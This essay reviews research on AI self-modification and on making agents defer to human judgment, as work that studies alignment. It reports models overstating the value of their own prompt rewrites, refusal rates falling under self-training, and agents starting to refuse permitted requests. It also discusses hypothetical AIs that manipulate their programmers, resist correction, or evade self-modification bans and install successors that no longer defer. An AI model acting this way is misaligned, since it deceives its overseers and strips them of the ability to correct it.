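*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) describes an experiment in which six models released between 2024 and 2025 could rewrite their own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. In every round, it drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that no further change would help. Changes carried over from one round to the next. Stroganov asked the model to become better in some runs and happier in others, and gave it no goal in the rest. Most of the 54 runs had a limit of 20 rounds, but Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101.

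Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, usually from the first version on. No model gave itself deception or power-seeking as a value. The wording was less stable, and 22 runs at some point stopped using words for at least one of honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty.

To test whether the rewrites were improvements, Stroganov took changes from the runs that asked for a better version and generated new answers with the old and new prompts. The model, still using its old prompt, then picked the better answer in a blind comparison. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the answers were shown in the opposite order.

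| Model | Runs it chose to end, of 9 | New version better | Old version better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The sixth model, Gemini-3 Pro, ended two of its nine runs, but it was no longer available for the comparison.

GPT-5.1 often adopted changes that failed by the standard it had held before the change. Its prompts became long and elaborate, while its old version tended to prefer the shorter, more focused answers. GPT-4o kept replacing adjectives and section titles, and described the results as major advances. It adopted 96% of its drafts, while Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 72% of its own. Most of the Claude models' successful changes came in the first round, when they replaced an empty prompt.

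In their 631 notes on these runs, the models never considered that a single test conversation might mislead by chance. They therefore risked the same error as a coding loop that keeps a version because of a lucky score. Each model also judged its own answers, so the comparison has no outside standard. It can detect a model approving changes it would otherwise reject, but not a flaw shared by the old and new versions.

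### When training changes the weights

The evidence of harmful drift is clearer when self-improvement changes the model's weights. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three small models for 500 steps using two methods in which a model learns from tasks it generates. The training rewarded task performance but not safety. The models initially refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. Their refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within the first 200 steps and ended at about 70% to 75%. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a similar decline in every model tested, and safety kept falling as self-training continued.

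Agents that learn from records of their past work can also become less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed such agents for up to 800 steps and found that their safety declined even when the recorded experience was harmless. Including past refusals in the records reduced unsafe actions, but it also made the agents refuse requests they should have accepted.

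In *SEABench* (2026), agents that had changed themselves failed safety checks in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, compared with 833 for unchanged agents. Self-improvement did not make every response less safe, however: only the changed agents failed in 514 cases, but only the unchanged agents failed in 242. The benchmark is designed to find difficult cases, so these rates don't predict how often agents would fail in ordinary use.

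The type of training also seems to matter. According to *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), models' alignment drifted when they learned to imitate example answers, and much of the drift came early. Alignment stayed comparatively stable under reinforcement learning with answers a program could check. Liu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning but found a decline, which is hard to reconcile with this result. The difference might come from the self-generated tasks or the small models, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

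Both papers test ways to hold a model closer to its starting point. Liu and colleagues link fewer than 2% of a model's internal features to refusing harmful requests. They limit how much those features can change, and report that this preserves safety with little loss of ability. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* instead penalizes any departure from the original model's behavior. The penalty reduces drift, but it discourages beneficial changes as well as harmful ones, so it can preserve the original model's mistakes.

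## Designers who leave the decision rule to later human judgment

A designer who holds an agent close to its starting point needs a good starting point. But philosophers still disagree about which decision theory is right, and somebody may build a powerful agent before they agree. The designer can pick a rule and hope it is right, or build an agent that will change its rule once people know more. AI alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated these options in 2016, beginning with which faults an agent will repair without help.

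### Faults that greater ability won't repair

In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses the term for a property with at least two possible versions, where an agent with any of them would want to keep the one it has. Yudkowsky's examples are utility functions, priors and decision theories. The designer has to get these right, because the agent won't see anything to correct. By contrast, an AI that doesn't understand general relativity, loses to people at poker or crashes when it sees a picture of a dolphin has a reason to fix these faults whatever its goals are.

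Utility functions are the clearest case because, as Omohundro argued, an agent judges a change of goals by its current goals. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. Yudkowsky assumes other things are equal, since Gandhi might take the pill if somebody would otherwise destroy a city. Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent is an exception, since it would take any pill that made it easier to satisfy.

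An agent that learns by the rules of probability wants its successors to have the same prior, or that prior updated on evidence. But evidence will correct most mistakes in a prior, as long as the prior gives the truth some probability. For example, a false belief about gravity won't survive many experiments. The designer has to worry about the mistakes that evidence corrects too slowly or not at all. Yudkowsky's example is the fault that makes an agent vulnerable to Pascal's mugging.

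Yudkowsky points out that causal decision theory isn't reflectively consistent, although updateless decision theory and Son-of-CDT, the theory a causal decision theorist would choose as a replacement, both appear to be. The LessWrong post *Why Reflective Stability is Important* goes further and predicts that an AI with a bad decision theory would immediately switch to a better one. A commenter objected that a bad theory might lead the agent to conclude wrongly that it was the best available.

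The results for particular rules support the commenter. The worst-case chooser facing a single coin toss keeps its rule, and the risk-averse agents in Pettigrew's calculations would give up only part of their caution. Even when an agent replaces its rule, it chooses the replacement by the old rule's standard, so the rule it ends up with depends on the one it started with. The designer's choice still matters, even if the original rule doesn't last.

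### Five dollars for ten billion lives

Yudkowsky described Pascal's mugging in 2007 and named it after Pascal's wager, the argument that a chance of infinite happiness is worth any finite sacrifice. A stranger asks you for $5 and threatens, if you refuse, to use powers from outside our universe to kill 10⁴⁰ people. You are almost certain that this is a lie, but suppose you give the threat a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The average number of lives that you save by paying is then

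10⁻³⁰ · 10⁴⁰ = 10¹⁰

or ten billion. An agent that maximizes expected utility and counts every life equally will pay, and it would pay far more than $5.

A more skeptical agent is safe only until the stranger names a bigger number. Under a prior like the one the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed, each extra bit in the shortest program that describes a hypothesis halves its probability. Suppose the stranger changes the number of victims from 10^100 to 10^(10^100). If the longer description takes 24 more bits, the threat becomes about 17 million times less probable. But the number of victims, now a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros, has grown by a far larger factor, so the expected number of victims is higher than before.

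Experience doesn't help much either. If a million strangers had made the original threat and all had been bluffing, the agent might consider the threat a million times less likely to be real, but it would still expect to save 10,000 lives by paying $5.

The agent would also reject an offer to make it ignore very small probabilities, because it would calculate that this change could lead to ten billion deaths the next time it met such a stranger. The problem depends on both the prior and a utility function with no upper limit. A designer who knew about it could impose a limit, or look for a reason to think that paying is as likely to cause such deaths as to prevent them. But an agent that values every additional life equally has no reason to want the limit.

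### Whether to settle the rule now

In a reply to Yudkowsky's article, Christiano agreed that such faults won't repair themselves, but saw two ways to deal with them. Designers could find the right settings and build a reflectively consistent system with them. Or they could build a system that defers to human judgments, including those people would make after more thought. This system would start with a provisional prior and decision theory, then adopt whatever people would endorse on reflection.

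Christiano thought the second approach was significantly more promising. An AI that defers to people about values already needs a way to find out what they would endorse and act on it, and the same techniques should work for decision theories and priors. If so, designers don't have to solve decision theory first.

Yudkowsky argued that the provisional settings could do catastrophic harm before anyone replaced them. The harm might come from some exotic failure, or from designers who lacked a good theory, used a less principled method and couldn't make the result safe. Christiano was not convinced, and found the argument especially weak for what he calls act-based agents. His Arbital post about them describes three kinds, which respectively do what the user would most approve of, what the user would tell them to do, and what the user would prefer them to do. All three work from the user's short-term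 preferences about the agent's actions, not from a distant goal.

Christiano expects these agents to tolerate mistakes. Even a very poor model of people is enough to predict that a user wouldn't approve of being killed. An agent that only roughly understands its user will still ask what to do and avoid manipulating the answer, which should eventually lead it to the right behavior. Christiano pictures the right behavior at the center of a huge crater of "good enough" behaviors, so designers only have to get the agent somewhere inside it.

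Christiano also considered the known exotic failures, and found that blackmail and Pascal's mugging didn't seem to come up for act-based agents. This is plausible if the agent asks only whether its user would approve of handing $5 to the mugger, since most users wouldn't and the agent has no need to multiply a probability of 10⁻³⁰ by a payoff of 10⁴⁰. In "simulation warfare", another of these failures, a distant superintelligence simulates an agent many times to influence what it believes about its situation. Christiano thought that the safeguards designers need for more ordinary failures would also prevent this one.

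Yudkowsky replied on Arbital that predicting human judgment might only move the problem into whatever makes the predictions. He imagined a designer who has never heard of Pascal's mugging. The designer gives an AI a prior like Solomonoff's and a utility function that adds up everyone's welfare, because both seem like reasonable approximations of how people think. The AI behaves well throughout training, but once it is powerful enough, it meets a case like the mugger's and does something bizarre.

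Suppose the same designer trains an AI to predict what people would do or approve of after long reflection. Yudkowsky worried that the most compact rule for predicting the training examples would be close to maximizing total welfare. The AI would then have learned the first AI's rule without anyone writing it down, and it would fail in the same case. The designer could catch the error only if they already knew about the problem and could see clearly how the system worked internally.

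Yudkowsky suspected that he and Christiano were imagining different machines. He thought Christiano might have in mind a superintelligence that had access to brain scans and would predict people well in every situation. Yudkowsky was thinking of a weaker system, because designers can't safely let an AI become that capable until they trust it. He also thought Christiano was assuming the AI was already corrigible, meaning that it would let people correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky worried about errors that would kill people before anyone noticed that a prediction was wrong.

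Christiano answered that he wasn't imagining superintelligences and felt just as confident about existing machine learning systems. In a comment on his post about act-based agents, he added that a model that expected people to approve of their own deaths would be making an objectively bad prediction, which would look comically bad to a person. The dispute was about how hard it is for a machine to notice that such a prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. He allowed that the prediction might look so obviously bad to us only because we are humans predicting other humans.

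This rejoinder works better for some errors than for others. A system that fails to predict that people don't want to die has probably failed many simpler tests. It is harder to predict what people would conclude about Pascal's mugging after years of reflection. Some careful philosophers accept that tiny chances of enormous benefits can outweigh everything else, so a model could predict that people would accept this too without being obviously wrong. In the same discussion, Ryan Carey pointed out that actions close to typical human ones may be good, but an agent that searches for the highest-scoring action may find one far from anything people do. The search would then favor the actions the model was most mistaken about.

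### Goals as guesses about what the makers meant

Fifteen years earlier, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) had proposed something close to Christiano's second approach. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could recover from its programmers' mistakes about its goals, its design and even the philosophy behind them. The AI would treat its goals as hypotheses about what its programmers meant, or should have meant.

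An AI that is certain of its goals will resist programmers who try to change them, but it will drop a step toward a goal if it learns that the step won't help, because it valued the step only as a means. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to also be willing to revise its highest goals, by treating them as its best current description of "Friendliness", the standard that the programmers were trying to convey.

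The programmers' statements are then evidence about this standard. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI is 90% confident that action X is friendly, and it has estimates of how often programmers comment and how often they err. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the AI expects the following.

| Programmers' response | Worlds where X is friendly | Worlds where it isn't | Chance that X is friendly, given the response |
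|---|---|---|---|
| "X is friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "X is unfriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| No comment | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

A single objection outweighs the AI's initial confidence. The AI also has a reason to keep listening. If asking raises its chance of making the right choice from 50% to 90%, it should ask and avoid any action that would prevent it from asking later.

Assigning probabilities to goals isn't enough to produce this behavior. If a designer attached a number to each goal and had the programmers' remarks raise or lower it, the AI might simply pursue whatever raised the numbers. Yudkowsky warns that "calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one." The AI needs to distinguish the standard itself from its description of the standard and from the remarks that serve as evidence about it.

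Four short dialogues show what happens when parts of the design are missing. In each, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI plans to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The first AI is certain of its goal and ignores his protests. The second wants him to be satisfied with its goals, so it decides to rewire his brain. The third understands that his words are evidence of what a sane version of him would want and agrees to change, but it has already transformed the Midwest. The fourth asks him first, because it reasons that a ten-second delay would do little harm if its plan was right and would prevent a disaster if the plan was wrong.

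However, trust in the programmers has limits. A young AI believes they are reliable mainly because they told it so, and unreliable programmers might have told it the same thing. If it later finds a 0.2% chance that people systematically overstate their confidence, nothing the programmers say can raise its confidence above 99.8%. An honest mistake about one question needn't cast doubt on their other statements, but a deliberate lie is worse because programmers who lied about the AI's goals might also have lied about how to detect lies.

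Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should look at how it came to exist and treat anything that interfered with the programmers' intentions along the way as an error, like a stray "q" in the word "friendly". If the programmers later conclude that this whole way of thinking was a mistake, the AI should ideally agree and rewrite itself without it. But Yudkowsky admitted that the AI needs some correct content to begin with. He had no argument for friendliness that could persuade a mind with no preferences at all.

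### Choosing whose judgment counts

A designer who has the agent defer to human judgment must therefore still make sure it is right about whose judgment to follow and what following it means, even though it may have the wrong decision theory for a while. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) precisely defines one kind of deference. If you defer completely to an adviser, you believe what you expect she would believe if she also had your evidence. An agent that applies this to people's considered judgment has to specify which people, how long they reflect and what they learn while they do. It also has to rely on its own expectation of what they would conclude.

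The agent is usually uncertain what people would approve of, so it needs a rule for acting under that uncertainty. Suppose it is 99% sure that people would, on reflection, refuse to pay the mugger, and 1% sure they would conclude that it should pay because of the ten billion lives. If it weighs each verdict by the number of lives at stake under it, the 1% chance still counts for 100 million expected lives, and the agent pays. If it does what people would most probably approve of, it refuses. The rule for deferring can therefore have the same fault that deference was supposed to correct. The agent can avoid this by asking the people concerned, provided they are available and it accepts a plain "no".

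People must also be competent to answer. Christiano accepts that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, and that users need to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems. He thinks this may be realistic because users can consult other AI systems or delegate to people they trust, and they could take days to evaluate a decision that an AI makes in seconds. To keep up with self-improvement, human judges need time between rounds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next.

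The agent's idea of deference could also be wrong. Suppose a designer tells it that people's purchases reveal what they want. After studying millions of purchases, it is certain that people want more sugar. When people tell it to stop adding sugar to their food, it concludes that they are embarrassed about what they really want and keeps adding it. Under the designer's assumption, it has nothing more to learn from people, so their objections don't change what it does.

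Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes this difficulty in general terms. The agent should recognize that its formula for depending on its programmers may be wrong, and should let them observe and correct its behavior for that reason. Adding a second formula and assigning it a probability wouldn't be enough, since both could be wrong. The entry suggests that this humility may have a simple central principle, but the kind of doubt it requires is hard to formalize.

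### Leaving the judge alone

An agent that depends on people's verdicts may try to influence them. The 2001 proposal gives it a reason not to. If the AI pressures its programmers until they would call X friendly whether or not it is, it learns nothing from their answer, and its confidence stays at 90%. But this protects the programmers only if the AI wants to know what is friendly and recognizes its own influence on their answer.

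The protection is weaker if the agent already has preferences about what it will come to value. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent that learns its values is also selecting them. Such an agent can be pictured as a series of agents, each using new information to set the values of the next. If the present agent cares about paperclips and expects people to tell it to care about something else, it has a reason to influence what they say or to prevent its successor from hearing it. To trust people in the sense that Demski and colleagues use, the agent must be able to change their choice and still not prefer to do so.

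### Passing deference on

An agent must also keep deferring to people after it modifies itself. At first, the agent in Yudkowsky's example has a good reason to build a successor that defers, since one that asks people has a 90% chance of choosing correctly and one that doesn't has only 50%. But if the agent came to believe that a more capable successor could predict people's answers and choose correctly 95% of the time without asking, it would install that successor. If the true figure were 60%, the change would make its choices worse and remove the conversations that could have revealed the mistake.

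A designer could instead require the agent to ask people first, whatever it expects to gain from asking. *Why Reflective Stability is Important* gives an example of how a fixed feature can fail. A designer proves that an AI's search for other programs is safe because it always stops after 100 attempts. If more attempts give better results, the AI has a reason to raise the limit, and the proof no longer applies once it does. The AI may also have a reason to get around an added ban on self-modification. A requirement to ask people first has the same weakness if the agent regards it only as a delay.

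Christiano's crater doesn't remove this risk, because an agent that starts inside the crater can still build a successor outside it. He expects people to supervise AI only until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it was when he wrote. Until then, the agent has to prefer successors that keep asking people, even when the agent is confident that it knows the answer.
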